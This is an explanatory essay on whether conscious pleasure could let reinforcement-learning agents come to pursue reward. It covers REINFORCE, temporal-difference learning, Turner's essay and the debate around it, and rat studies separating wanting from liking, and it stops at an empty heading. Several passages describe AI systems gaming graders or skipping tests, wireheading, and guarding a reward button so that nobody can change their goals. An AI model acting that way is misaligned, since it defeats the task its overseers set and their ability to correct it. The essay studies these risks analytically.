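# Whether felt pleasure makes reward something an AI can learn to pursue

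## Reward, pleasure and goals: the terms and the argument

Reinforcement learning methods train an agent by trial and error. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program or a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The agent acts, the training process computes a number called the reward signal from what it did, and an algorithm uses that number to change the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Researchers disagree about how this affects the agent's goals. On one view, the agent only gets better at whatever earned the reward and never comes to want the reward. On another view, consciousness matters because an agent that feels reward as pleasure, and can notice the feeling, has something in its own mind that training could turn into a goal.

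A robot might be trained to put away trash in an office. Each time a piece of trash lands in the bin, the training process issues a reward of +1 and adjusts the robot's neural network. In the first case, the robot feels nothing. When it picks up a can that its camera has detected and drops it into the bin, the adjustment makes it slightly more likely to do the same the next time a can is in view. After thousands of repetitions, the robot is very good at clearing trash, and nothing inside it has needed to represent the reward.

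Now suppose the robot also feels pleasure with each +1, and can notice the feeling, remember it and expect it again. The scores and the algorithm are the same as before, but the robot can now think about a pleasant feeling as well as cans and bins. In time it might clear trash to get that feeling, or leave the trash where it is once it finds a quicker way to get the feeling.

### How reward changes an agent

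Sutton and Barto (2018), in the *Introduction* to their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, divide a learning system into a policy, a reward signal, a value function and, in some systems, a model of the environment. The policy maps the situations the agent perceives to the actions it takes. The robot's policy is the neural network, which gives each action a probability. For a given camera image, these might be 0.5 for gripping and 0.5 for driving on. The reward signal is the single number the agent receives at each step. A value function, or value estimate, is a learned prediction of how much reward will follow from a given state, so the office kitchen after lunch can have a high value for the robot even though entering it earns no reward. A model of the environment predicts what will happen next and lets the agent plan.

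Sutton and Barto compare reward to pleasure and pain, and value to a more farsighted judgement of how pleased we are with our situation. They mean this as an analogy, but one would have to take it literally to draw a conclusion about goals from it.

Many algorithms change the policy directly. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out the basic method, which he named REINFORCE. In its simplest form, the step after each action is:

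Δθ = α × r × ∇θ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the set of policy parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and Δθ is the change in them. The learning rate α is a positive number that sets the step size, and r is the reward. The term π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. The gradient, written ∇θ, lists for each parameter how fast the logarithm of that probability rises as the parameter increases. It therefore points in the direction that makes the action just taken more probable, and the reward sets how far the parameters move that way.

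Suppose a single parameter θ sets the robot's probability of gripping a can through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0 the robot grips half the time. The gradient after a grip equals one minus the probability of gripping, which is 0.5. With a learning rate of 1 and a reward of 1, θ rises to 0.5 and the probability of gripping rises to 62%. Another rewarded grip raises it to 71%. A grip that earns 0 changes nothing. Williams's general formula subtracts a baseline from the reward, such as a running average of past rewards, so that a below-average result makes the action less probable. The baseline can also be zero, as in this example.

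Williams proved that, on average, these steps move the parameters in a direction that increases expected reward. In the formula, though, r only scales the change to the parameters. The policy computes action probabilities from the state s, so unless an engineer adds r to s, the robot's network never receives r as input, however many updates it goes through.

Other algorithms learn value estimates. Their central quantity is the temporal-difference error:

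δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the estimated value of the state the agent was in, V(s′) is the estimated value of the state it has moved to, and r is the reward at that step. (Many versions shrink V(s′) a little so that distant reward counts for less.) The sum r + V(s′) is a new estimate of the earlier state's value, made one step later when the reward is known, and δ is the new estimate minus the old one. The algorithm then adds α times δ to V(s), which lowers V(s) if δ is negative. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) illustrates the error with a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese. The sound had no value before and the cheese brings a reward of 1, so δ is 1 and the sound's value goes up.

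With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of having a can in view rises from 0 to 0.1 when the robot puts its first can in the bin. On the next round, moving from the kitchen door to a view of a can yields a δ of 0.1 before any reward arrives, and the value of standing at the door rises to 0.01. Over many rounds, value spreads backwards from the bin to the can to the door. Once the predictions are right, δ falls to zero and the estimates stop changing, even if the robot keeps receiving reward. An algorithm can also use δ instead of r in the policy step, so that an action becomes more likely when it turns out better than the agent's estimates predicted.

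Each of these rules addresses the problem of credit assignment, which is deciding which of the thoughts, features and actions that preceded a reward to strengthen. The problem is hard because reward often comes late. Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, gives the example of food, whose nutritional value the gut can assess only long after the bite. In his simulation, a starting state leads three times in ten to a morsel whose reward arrives at the tenth step, and the value of the starting state rises slowly, with many fluctuations, towards its correct level of 0.3. Williams has a less selective rule for long episodes that end in a single reward. It gives every action in the episode the same multiplier, so a needless bump into a chair gets the same multiplier as a useful grip, and the bumps average out only over many episodes.

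Credit also spreads over the features inside a network. In one of Williams's simplest networks, the change to each connection is proportional to the activity of the input that feeds it. A feature that was inactive when the robot acted therefore gets no credit, whatever the reward.

Textbooks often call reward the agent's goal. Sutton and Barto write that the reward signal "defines the goal of a reinforcement learning problem". This describes the problem an engineer sets and leaves open whether the trained agent has that goal. De Font-Reaulx distinguishes between reward as the signal that updates the agent and reward as what the agent tries to achieve, two roles that the standard theory gives to one number. Critics of calling reward the agent's goal accept that reward updates the agent but deny that it normally becomes what the agent pursues.

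### What counts as pursuing reward

An agent pursues reward if it reliably chooses reward with the task left undone over the completed task without reward. A person, for example, might choose between eating pizza without the reward it normally triggers and getting that reward without the pizza. The robot's choice is between a button that sends +1 while the trash stays on the floor and a clean room with the reward switched off. If it chooses the button across many settings, it pursues reward. An agent could meet this test without explicitly calculating reward, because the test concerns only its choices.

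A robot can earn a great deal of reward without having reward as its goal. During training, reward always came with putting trash in the bin, so a robot that cares only about clean floors and one that cares only about reward would have identical scores. Telling them apart would require a choice like the one with the button, which separates reward from putting trash in the bin.

Exploiting loopholes in a task, which engineers call reward hacking or specification gaming, is also different from pursuing reward. The robot might learn to tip over the bin and put the same trash away again, and a language model asked to write a program might just write in the answers that the tests expect. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a model that marks difficult tests to be skipped out of a narrow learned habit, without considering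 how its work will be scored. They reserve the term reward-seeking for a model that acts on its beliefs about what the grader (whatever scores its output) rewards, and note that a model can do either without the other. Their definition is broader than the choice test because it includes a model that seeks high scores as a means to another aim, such as escaping modification. By their measure, reward-seeking increased over the training of one OpenAI model.

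An agent wireheads when it raises its own reward signal directly instead of doing what the designers meant the signal to reward. The name comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to send current through a wire in their brains, and kept pressing for hours without stopping to eat or drink. A program could wirehead by overwriting the place in memory where its reward is stored. An agent can pursue reward without being able to wirehead, because it may have no way to reach the reward mechanism. The desire to wirehead can vary in strength. Most people would like to feel better, other things equal, but few would give up everything else they care about to do so.

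### Feeling a pleasure and noticing it

Felt pleasure is a conscious experience that feels good to its owner, but "conscious" is ambiguous. In *Concepts of Consciousness*, Block distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when tasting sugar or stubbing a toe. Block admits that he cannot define this without circularity and can only point to examples. A state is access-conscious if its content is freely available for reasoning and the rational control of action, including speech. The two usually occur together, but Block describes a case in which they might not. In it, a person represses a vivid mental image that remains an experience but is unavailable for reasoning or speech. The robot's glow is a phenomenal state. If it were inaccessible like the repressed image, the robot would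 still feel it but could not use it to reason or to control its actions.

Besides the glow, the robot would need introspective access, the ability to detect one of its own internal states and use that information in thought, choice or report. Kammerer and Frankish (2023), in *What forms could introspective systems take?*, define introspection as a process by which a system represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour as it goes along. They intend the definition to fit animals and artificial minds as well as people, and they add that the system need not represent the state *as* a mental state. A robot could thus introspect its glow with no idea of pleasure or of minds, and represent it as something like "the thing that happens at the bin". That representation would already be a reward concept in the broad sense, meaning any representation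 an agent has of its own reward, whether as "feeling good" or as "being scored highly".

*Introspection* (2010), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets stricter minimal conditions. An introspective process must produce judgements only about one's own mind, and only about what is going on in it now or was a moment ago. Kammerer and Frankish also count processes that work on other minds, such as interpreting one's own behaviour as one would interpret someone else's. But they exclude a scientist who works out their own state of mind from a brain scan, because scans do not usually supply the information in time to guide what the scientist is doing. Similarly, a robot that read its training log after the day's work would learn about its reward, but not by introspection.

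### The felt-reward argument

The argument that conscious pleasure makes reward a learnable goal has four premises:

1. The agent feels its reward signal as pleasure.
2. The agent has introspective access to that pleasure, and so represents it.
3. Credit assignment attaches value to what the agent represents when reward arrives.
4. The pleasure thereby becomes something the agent wants for itself, and the reward becomes so with it.

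The first premise requires the +1 in the training process and the robot's felt pleasure to be the same event, or at least to occur together reliably. People sometimes accept this quickly, reasoning that if a system learns from reward and is conscious, success must feel good to it. *The talker feeler gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this reasoning and questions it, on the ground that optimisation doesn't require feeling.

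Introspective access matters because an agent cannot want or plan for something it has no representation of. You might love a tune you have never heard, but you cannot be looking forward to it now. The robot without feeling has no representation of reward, so each update can only act on its representations of cans, grips and bins. The robot with the glow also has that feeling in its mind, and the feeling occurs whenever the reward does.

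Credit assignment can then apply to the glow. If a feature representing the glow is active when the robot reaches for a can, the update strengthens the connections from that feature as well as those from the features representing the can. The glow comes after the first rewarded grip, so it can't have contributed to that grip. By the hundredth, the robot may predict the glow as it reaches, and that prediction can receive credit. In a system with value estimates, states that include the glow would come to have high value, as would the states that lead to them.

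The glow might have high value only as a sign that the work is going well, just as a driver is glad to see a full fuel gauge without caring about the needle. The last premise adds that the robot seeks the glow as an end. Since the glow and the reward signal come together, a robot that seeks the glow is also seeking its reward signal, even if it knows nothing about reinforcement learning.

If all four premises hold, reward becomes *one* of the things the agent wants. That is less than reward pursuit as the choice test defines it, because a robot that wants both the glow and clean floors may choose clean floors when it cannot have both. The robot will reliably go for the button only if its desire for the glow outweighs its other desires, and the argument by itself does not establish how strong that desire will be.

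### The same work without feeling

A rival claim keeps credit assignment but drops pleasure. Suppose the robot feels nothing but accurately represents how it is trained: a sensor in the bin registers each piece of trash, a computer turns the sensor's output into a +1, and an algorithm then adjusts the network. The robot then has a model of the reward channel, meaning a representation of what produces its reward and in response to what. Standard theory allows for such a model. Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats the computation of reward as external to the agent, even when the hardware is inside the agent's body, because the agent cannot change it at will. But the agent often knows a good deal about how that computation works, and the boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of the agent's control, "not of its knowledge".

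The rival claim is that this knowledge does everything pleasure and introspection were supposed to do. It gives the robot a representation of reward, something like "the sensor is about to fire", which is active when the update comes. The update can credit that representation by the same rule that would have credited the glow. This is more than a thought experiment, because language models have read a great deal about rewards, graders and training before their own reinforcement learning begins.

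Someone who holds the rival claim can agree that pleasure would give an agent a concept of reward. The disagreement is over whether anything else would. If a robot that feels pleasure but knows nothing about sensors could come to want its reward, and a robot that knows its own wiring but feels nothing could not, then consciousness matters to what training produces. If the unfeeling robot could as well, pleasure is just one way for an agent to get that concept.

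In an intermediate case, a robot might have an internal detector that fires with every +1, but the robot feels nothing when it fires and doesn't understand where the +1 comes from. Its network would receive a regular internal sign of reward, as the glowing robot's does. If this robot could also learn to want whatever sets off the detector, then the glow would matter to the felt-reward argument because the robot can detect it, not because of how it feels.

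## The view that reward reinforces behaviour without becoming a goal

The best-known case against treating reward as a trained agent's goal is *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay by alignment researcher Alex Turner on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety forum. Turner argues that neural-network agents trained by reinforcement learning "will not come to intrinsically and primarily value their reward signal". His claim is compatible with an agent wanting reward a little, or wanting it as a means to something else.

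### The pizza and the button

Turner's first example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends after work. When they take a bite, the taste releases reward in the brain, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. These might include the thoughts that it will be fun to see friends and that the pizza shop is nearby, and the movement that brings the slice to the mouth. None of these is about reward. The process makes the person more likely to go for pizza in similar situations, but it doesn't have to make them want reward.

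If the person had been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", credit assignment would strengthen that thought too, and after enough meals the person would often act because they expected reward. Turner calls this a path to wireheading. But the person would also have been thinking about the shop and the food, and those thoughts would share the credit.

Turner suspects that the word "reward" misleads people, because in ordinary English a reward is something pleasant. He suggests "cognition-updater" instead, because reward updates cognition. Suppose someone trains the trash robot by pressing a cognition-updater button each time it puts a can in the bin. The updates strengthen its habits of spotting trash and picking it up. The robot then works out what the button does and considers pressing it. It can predict that the resulting update would make it press the button more often. But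 it has no obvious reason to want that, because its training has strengthened thoughts about trash, and pressing the button doesn't put any trash in the bin.

The robot might even have a reason to leave the button alone. If it wants the trash put away and knows that pressing the button would make it want to press buttons, it can foresee that less trash would end up in the bin. An agent with almost any other goal could reason the same way. Turner thinks people don't usually wirehead because they have come to care about things like dogs, and wireheading would make them stop caring. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, adds that the robot might still want control of the button, to stop anyone from changing its goals. A robot that guarded its button would therefore not necessarily be pursuing reward.

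Turner also denies that reward measures how good an outcome is. Engineers often give extra reward for intermediate steps, such as moving towards a can, to speed up learning, even when they see no value in the steps themselves. De Font-Reaulx agrees that reward is not the agent's target but thinks it serves as evidence of how valuable things are. He compares it to the signal from the retina, which updates our estimate of how far away an object is, although the estimate is about the object and not the retina. An agent that treated reward this way would have no reason to press its own reward button, because it would know that the resulting reward was misleading, much as people discount an optical illusion once they know its source. However, if the signal were always misleading, as when sweetness is used as a sign that food is healthy, the agent's value estimates would never become accurate.

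### One update in numbers

A single policy gradient step shows what the button does to the robot. Suppose the robot can either grip a can or drive on. Its network computes a score for each action, called a logit, and turns the two logits into probabilities:

π(grip) = e^(z₁) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂))

Here z₁ is the logit for gripping and z₂ is the logit for driving on. Both start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.5. The learning rate is 1, and the robot grips the can and receives a reward of 1. Under Williams's rule, the logit of the chosen action rises by the learning rate times the reward times one minus the action's probability, which gives 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. The other logit falls by the learning rate times the reward times its own action's probability, which gives 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The logits are now 0.5 and −0.5, and the probability of gripping is 1.65 / (1.65 + 0.61), or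 about 0.73. In the earlier example with a single parameter, the same reward raised it only to 0.62, because only one number changed. A reward of 2 would have raised it to 0.88 here.

As in the earlier example, the network never receives the reward as an input. The only lasting effect of the reward of 1 is a stronger tendency to grip.

The same arithmetic applies to the features inside the network. Suppose one feature is active when the camera shows a can, and another is active when the robot expects reward. Each has a connection to gripping and a connection to driving on. All four connections start at 0, and each logit is the sum of its connections from the active features. If only the can feature is active when the robot grips, its connection to gripping rises to 0.5 and its connection to driving on falls to −0.5, while the other feature's connections stay at 0. If both features are active,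 the connections from both change by these amounts. With no can in view, an expectation of reward would then make the robot grip with a probability of 0.73.

Training also strengthens a thought about reward less if the thought first appears late. Once the robot grips cans with a probability of 0.99, another rewarded grip changes each active connection by only 0.01. An expectation of reward that first arose then would gain a fiftieth of what it would have gained at the start. Turner makes this point, known as gradient starvation, about an agent that already grabs any lollipop it sees, which leaves training little to strengthen.

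The two features in this small network are fixed, but real training also changes the connections that lead into a feature, so it can build features that were not there at the start. Turner corrected his essay on a related point in November 2022. He had written that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but he accepted that this is not true in general and instead described reward as making certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. He had also written that an agent that doesn't think about reward before getting it will not come to seek it. He replaced this with the weaker claim that the most direct way for an agent to become a reward seeker is to be acting for reward already. On the revised view, an agent that doesn't think about reward is unlikely to come to pursue it, but it could.

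### Whether training selects for wanting reward

One objection is that the robot might think early in training that putting trash away leads to reward, and the updates would then strengthen this thought. Turner replies by asking why a robot trained in a room with blue walls wouldn't think that putting trash away leads to the wall being blue, and come to care about blue walls. Blue walls accompany every success in that room, as reward does, but this doesn't explain why the robot would think about them when it decides what to do.

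This comparison is limited because a robot that trains in many rooms will see walls of many colours, while reward accompanies success in every room. Turner accepts that if an agent trains on tasks as different as mazes and sonnets, training could reinforce thoughts about reward on every task, but thoughts about mazes only on mazes. He adds that training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities. The comparison also works best for a robot with no internal sign of reward. A robot that felt pleasure with each +1 could notice that feeling at every success, whatever the room.

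Turner also disputes the common argument that training selects agents for high reward and will therefore produce agents that seek it. He points out that evolution selected people for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success in passing on genes, including the copies that relatives carry, yet few people have this as their aim. Selecting for something therefore doesn't guarantee an agent that wants it, though it may sometimes produce one. He also argues, more concretely, that training selects for whatever goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects.

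Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, disagreed in a comment on the essay, arguing that reward and the intended task never match perfectly in practice. An agent that understands the world well will usually score higher by choosing whatever it expects to earn reward than by trying to do the task, and Christiano expects training to favour this strategy over time. Lukas Finnveden, another AI researcher, gave the example that a model trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like. If a person scored the trash robot's work from photographs, the robot could earn the same reward by pushing trash out of the frame.

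Turner replies that an agent learns only from what it does. The theorems that guarantee the best possible policy assume that the agent keeps trying everything. One method they cover, value iteration, repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, its value would eventually reach your current state, and you would go to get it. Turner points out that real agents don't explore this thoroughly, since one that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

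An agent that understands its own training could also avoid certain experiences on purpose. Turner imagines one that has learned to want raspberries, which earn a reward of 1, and then finds a maze with a blueberry worth 100. If it foresees that eating the blueberry would make it want blueberries instead, it can stay out of the maze and never get the update. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, compares this to a person avoiding addictive drugs. Byrnes would still soften the essay's claim from "won't" seek reward to "won't necessarily". He thinks that after a few successes an agent might want the task, the reward or both, and that it is hard to predict which.

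Avoidance works best when reward diverges from the task in only a few recognisable situations. The robot can keep away from a button on the wall, but not from photographs that someone takes every day. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, adds that training in a complicated environment rewards trying new things in case they turn out well, and that this habit could lead an agent to the experiences it would need to avoid. Christiano's objection is therefore stronger for a grader that is slightly wrong on every task than for a button the robot has never touched. Turner agrees that if the robot presses the button by chance early on, credit assignment will make it more likely to press it again. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can understand what pressing it would do.

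### Pleasure without the pizza

Turner grants that people usually have a weak motivation to seek pleasant experiences. In a footnote, he imagines someone about to eat pizza who can have either the pizza without the pleasure or the pleasure without the pizza. He thinks most people would take the pleasure, unless they were very hungry and needed the food. If all they wanted was to have eaten pizza, they would choose the pizza. This is his guess, and he cites no experiment.

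Turner's concession supports the idea that an agent can want a pleasure it feels, but it doesn't show that the agent would also come to want its reward signal. If pleasure were the brain's reward signal, these people would be choosing reward without the task, at least in this case. But Turner writes in the same footnote that he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's reward prediction error, the counterpart of the temporal-difference error δ, and that he doesn't think they are the same.

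He also regards people as the best remaining evidence that an agent can value reward for its own sake, since some seem to value it strongly and many weakly. He expects generally intelligent agents to develop similar desires, but later and more weakly than their other desires. Christiano doubts that the human case is informative, because brains seem to do much more than reinforcement learning. Our fear of death and our hopes for our children, for example, may not come from reward. If Christiano is right, people's reluctance to wirehead and their taste for pleasure are both weak evidence about trained AI systems.

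### Agents that plan with a model

Some critics object that the argument covers too few kinds of agent. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which train agents that have no built-in model for predicting what their actions will lead to. The limited argument still covers REINFORCE and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, were among the algorithms that popularised this kind of training for language models. But the essay did not analyse language models, and Turner has since accepted that they may begin reinforcement learning with thoughts about reward, because of the text they were previously trained on.

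A model-based agent predicts the results of its actions before choosing one. If it ranks those results by how much reward each would bring, it pursues reward by design. Suppose the robot's model predicts a reward of 10 from an hour of putting away trash and 3,600 from pressing the button once a second for an hour. The robot will choose the button even if it has never pressed it. No earlier thought about reward needs strengthening, because the robot already uses predictions of reward to plan. Turner agrees about the extreme case, AIXI, a theoretical agent that computes which plan will bring the most reward, and writes that it would wirehead forever. But he replies that, as far as he knows, no real training method leads towards AIXI.

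Many practical planners look only a limited number of steps ahead and use learned value estimates for what comes after. A robot that learned its estimates by putting away trash may give a high value to holding a can and no value to standing beside the button. If the button press is further ahead than the robot plans, the robot has no reason to go there. But some planners also train their value estimates on simulated futures, so the predicted reward from the button could raise those estimates before the robot ever touches it.

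Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, argued in another comment that Turner's raspberry-eater makes little sense as a planner. If it can predict how the blueberry's reward would change it, it can also predict the reward itself, so it should pursue that reward. Cannell expects that EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games by planning with a learned model, would take the blueberry. Turner answers that people recognised vices long before they knew anything about the brain's reward system, because they saw that giving in once made them more likely to give in again. An agent could likewise avoid a reward because of how that reward would change it, though Turner doesn't know when an agent would do this.

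Charlie Steiner, who also works on AI alignment, proposed a way to test some of these claims. An agent in a simple grid world has an easy task near its starting point, and a panel of buttons elsewhere in the grid determines its reward. An automatic system sets the buttons to reflect whether the agent did the task, but 1% of the time it sets them to give a random reward. The agent can also walk over and change the buttons itself. Steiner expects an ordinary policy gradient agent to learn the task and ignore the buttons if pressing them at random usually ends badly. He expects a sizeable share of model-based agents to learn to set them. Turner replied that he would make similar predictions, but they differed over programs designed to explore very thoroughly, which Steiner thinks would seek out the buttons.

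### Planners that training creates

An agent trained by a model-free method may still learn or plan in ways of its own. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained a small recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier steps, on a series of two-armed slot machines. Each arm paid 1 or 0 with a hidden probability, and the network had 100 pulls on each machine. At every pull, its inputs were its last action and the resulting reward. After 20,000 machines, the researchers froze the network's connections and tested it on new machines. It still worked out which arm to prefer on each one, and it did better than two standard algorithms, though not as well as the optimal one. Without reward as an input, it performed at chance.

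Researchers call this meta-learning, because one learning process has produced another. If the payouts swap after training, a simple network that has learned to pull the left arm and receives no information about reward will keep pulling left. A network like the one Wang and colleagues trained can use its recent losses to change arms, even though its connections no longer change. So a policy gradient method can produce an agent that keeps track of reward and acts to get more of it. Turner's evolution analogy can also be used to make this point, since evolution has no model of the world but produced people who plan.

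The experiment does not show that the network pursues reward in the sense of the choice test, because getting the payout is the whole task on a slot machine. The network may use payouts only as evidence of which arm is better, much as de Font-Reaulx's agent would. The researchers also gave the network its reward as an input. The robot in the worked example above received no such input, so it would need some other sign of reward before it could learn in this way.

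An inner planner may also make plans about something other than reward. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a concept from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. They did so far better than probes that saw only the board. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets, and in some cases the agent planned a short route, detected that it wouldn't work and switched to a longer one. The researchers could steer the agent by changing these internal plans.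 *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reverse-engineers much of the mechanism that builds such plans in the same type of network.

These plans are about boxes and squares, as we would expect if Turner is right. But Bush and colleagues looked only for concepts they had chosen in advance, so the agent may also represent reward somewhere in its network.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about decision theory and AI safety, described in a comment how an agent that receives its reward as an input might come to want it. A curious agent notices the reward, finds that it depends on its own behaviour, and asks itself whether it should try to increase it. At first it may answer no. But a slightly different agent that answered yes would get more reward, so training would push the original agent towards answering yes. Pope objected that policy gradient methods can't look ahead like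 this, because there is nothing to reinforce if the agent never tries answering yes. Matthew Gray, another commenter, replied that a network might contain a parameter for how hard it tries to get reward, and that the gradient would increase that parameter. Turner answered that this assumes a network already set up to seek reward, which was the point in dispute.

### What the view denies

The felt-reward argument and Turner's both depend on credit assignment. His pizza-eater who thinks about how rewarding the meal will be resembles the robot that looks forward to its glow. If the robot could notice its glow from the first day of training, its thoughts about reward would arise early enough to receive a good share of the credit.

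Turner would still have two doubts about the argument. He would question the first premise because he does not think pleasure and the brain's reward signal are the same. He also expects training to reinforce thoughts about cans and bins alongside thoughts about the glow, so the desire for the glow might stay weaker than the desire for a clean floor. Even so, Turner writes that reward *can* become an agent's goal, but he denies that reinforcement learning will make an agent want reward by default, unless thoughts about reward were already present for training to reinforce.

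## Whether the training signal and felt pleasure are the same thing

Turner doubts that pleasure is the brain's reward signal. The felt-reward argument starts from a similar claim, that the agent feels its reward signal as pleasure. Nobody can yet check that claim in a machine, but neuroscientists can alter one part of an animal's brain and see how its response to food changes. Their experiments separate three things that people often call reward: the signal that drives learning, the pleasure reaction to a thing (liking) and the motivational pull of that thing (wanting).

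### Dopamine and the learning signal

The best-known candidate for the brain's learning signal is dopamine, a chemical that neurons in the midbrain release into regions such as the nucleus accumbens, which helps control motivation. Dayan cites substantial evidence that short bursts of activity in at least some of these neurons encode the temporal-difference error δ, the gap between a new estimate of value and the old one. After long training, the neurons stop responding to food and respond instead to the light or sound that signals it. The theory predicts this, because food that an animal fully expects produces no error.

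If dopamine were pleasure, an expected meal should give very little pleasure, yet people enjoy meals they knew were coming. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, raise a similar objection. They acknowledge that some of the dopamine recordings followed more than 10,000 trials, by which time eating may have become a habit that gave little pleasure. Pleasure might also correspond to r, the reward itself, which stays the same however well the animal predicts it.

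Not everyone accepts that dopamine is a learning signal. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, point out that most experiments keep animals' hunger or thirst constant. The reward a cue predicts and the cue's attractiveness therefore rise and fall together, so dopamine could be tracking either one.

*Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) distinguishes wanting from a considered desire for some future outcome. Wanting in this sense draws an animal towards a thing and can make mere signs of that thing attractive too. When a lever slides out of the wall to signal food, some rats sniff, nibble and bite the lever. Some people addicted to crack cocaine scrabble after white granules that they know are not cocaine.

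### Liking without wanting, and wanting without liking

Rats show that they want food by choosing it, eating it or pressing a lever for it. To measure liking separately, researchers run a liquid into the rat's mouth through a tube and film its face and paws. Sugar makes rats stick out their tongues rhythmically and lick their paws, while bitter quinine makes them gape, shake their heads and rub their chins. Newborn babies, apes and monkeys make related faces. Berridge and Robinson gave each rat one millilitre over a minute and scored the film in slow motion. They counted up to two seconds of continuous tongue movement as one reaction, so that common movements wouldn't swamp rare ones.

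They used this method to test whether rats still like sugar when they have almost no dopamine. They injected a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons into the brains of 28 rats, and a harmless solution into 10 others. Rats with this damage will starve even when food is within reach, so the researchers fed them by tube. They analysed only the 12 rats that ate nothing on their own during the tests. Eight of these had lost more than 98% of the dopamine in the neostriatum, another region that dopamine neurons supply, and three of the eight had lost over 99% both there and in the nucleus accumbens.

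The 12 damaged rats made as many liking reactions to sugar as the undamaged rats did, and both groups reacted more to a stronger solution. The eight rats with the greatest losses in the neostriatum made more liking reactions than the undamaged rats, averaging 5.9 against 3.3, but the three most depleted rats showed no such difference. In a second experiment, the researchers gave eight of the damaged rats and seven undamaged ones a new sweet drink, followed each time by an injection that made them ill. After three pairings, both groups made fewer liking reactions and more gapes and other signs of disgust.

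Liking therefore persists when wanting is gone. If dopamine is the learning signal, liking is something else, because it remains when dopamine is nearly absent. But the damaged rats also learned a new dislike, so at least some learning about rewards doesn't require dopamine. If the learning signal is elsewhere in the brain, the experiment doesn't show whether liking is part of it.

Raising dopamine has the opposite effect. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) describes mice with a mutation that leaves 70% more dopamine than normal in the gaps between neurons. In a runway with a sweet reward at the end, they left the start box sooner than ordinary mice, paused less and needed fewer trials to learn. They made no more liking reactions than ordinary mice when they tasted sugar.

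Liking does respond to opioids, a family of chemicals that includes morphine and some that the brain makes itself. In *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, Murata and Berridge (2026) injected an opioid drug into a region at the base of the rat forebrain that receives signals about smell. Thirteen rats received the drug near the brain's midline, and 12 received it further to the side. The researchers compared each rat's reactions to weak sugar water with its own reactions after an inactive injection. Near the midline, the drug raised the number of liking reactions to 173% of the usual level. Further to the side, it cut the number to 61%. The drug produced no liking reactions before the sugar arrived, so it changed the rats' response to a taste but did not cause that response by itself.

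Opioids can also push liking and wanting in opposite directions. According to Berridge and colleagues, an opioid drug doubles or triples rats' liking reactions when it acts on a spot of about a cubic millimetre in one part of the nucleus accumbens. Further back, the same drug reduces liking but still makes the rats eat more. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* reports that rats eat two to eight times the normal amount wherever in this part the drug goes. Ordinary liking doesn't seem to need opioids in the cubic-millimetre spot. *Endocannabinoid-Enhanced “Liking” in Nucleus Accumbens Shell Hedonic Hotspot Requires Endogenous Opioid Signals* (Mitchell, Berridge and Mahler, 2018) found that blocking them there did not change reactions to sugar.

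### From reactions to feelings

The first premise is about felt pleasure, but a rat's tongue movements are only indirect evidence of feeling. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) describes a dispute with the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, who treats verbal reports as the best evidence of emotion and thinks science can't determine whether animals feel anything. Berridge replies that we lack proof of other people's feelings too. But pleasure reactions can occur in people who are unaware of them, so the experiments on rats need support from human reports.

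People's reports show much the same split between wanting and liking. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews studies in which drugs that suppress dopamine reduced how much people wanted rewards, including other drugs, but not how much they liked them. People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, gave normal pleasure ratings to sugar and milkshakes, even when they were apathetic about getting them.

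Cocaine is harder to explain, because it raises dopamine and feels very good. Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that the drug also triggers the release of the brain's own opioids, or that people partly mistake intense wanting for pleasure. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that some prominent addiction researchers still write as if a loss of dopamine reduced pleasure.

*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* treats the split as an exception to the normal case, in which wanting depends on how rewarding a thing is. On this view, the clearest exceptions often come from artificial interference with dopamine, as in addiction. The experiments are compatible with this, since they use toxins, mutations and injections to separate things that usually go together. A weaker form of the first premise could also still be true, in which pleasure usually accompanies the learning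 signal but is not the same thing.

### Pressing a lever without pleasure

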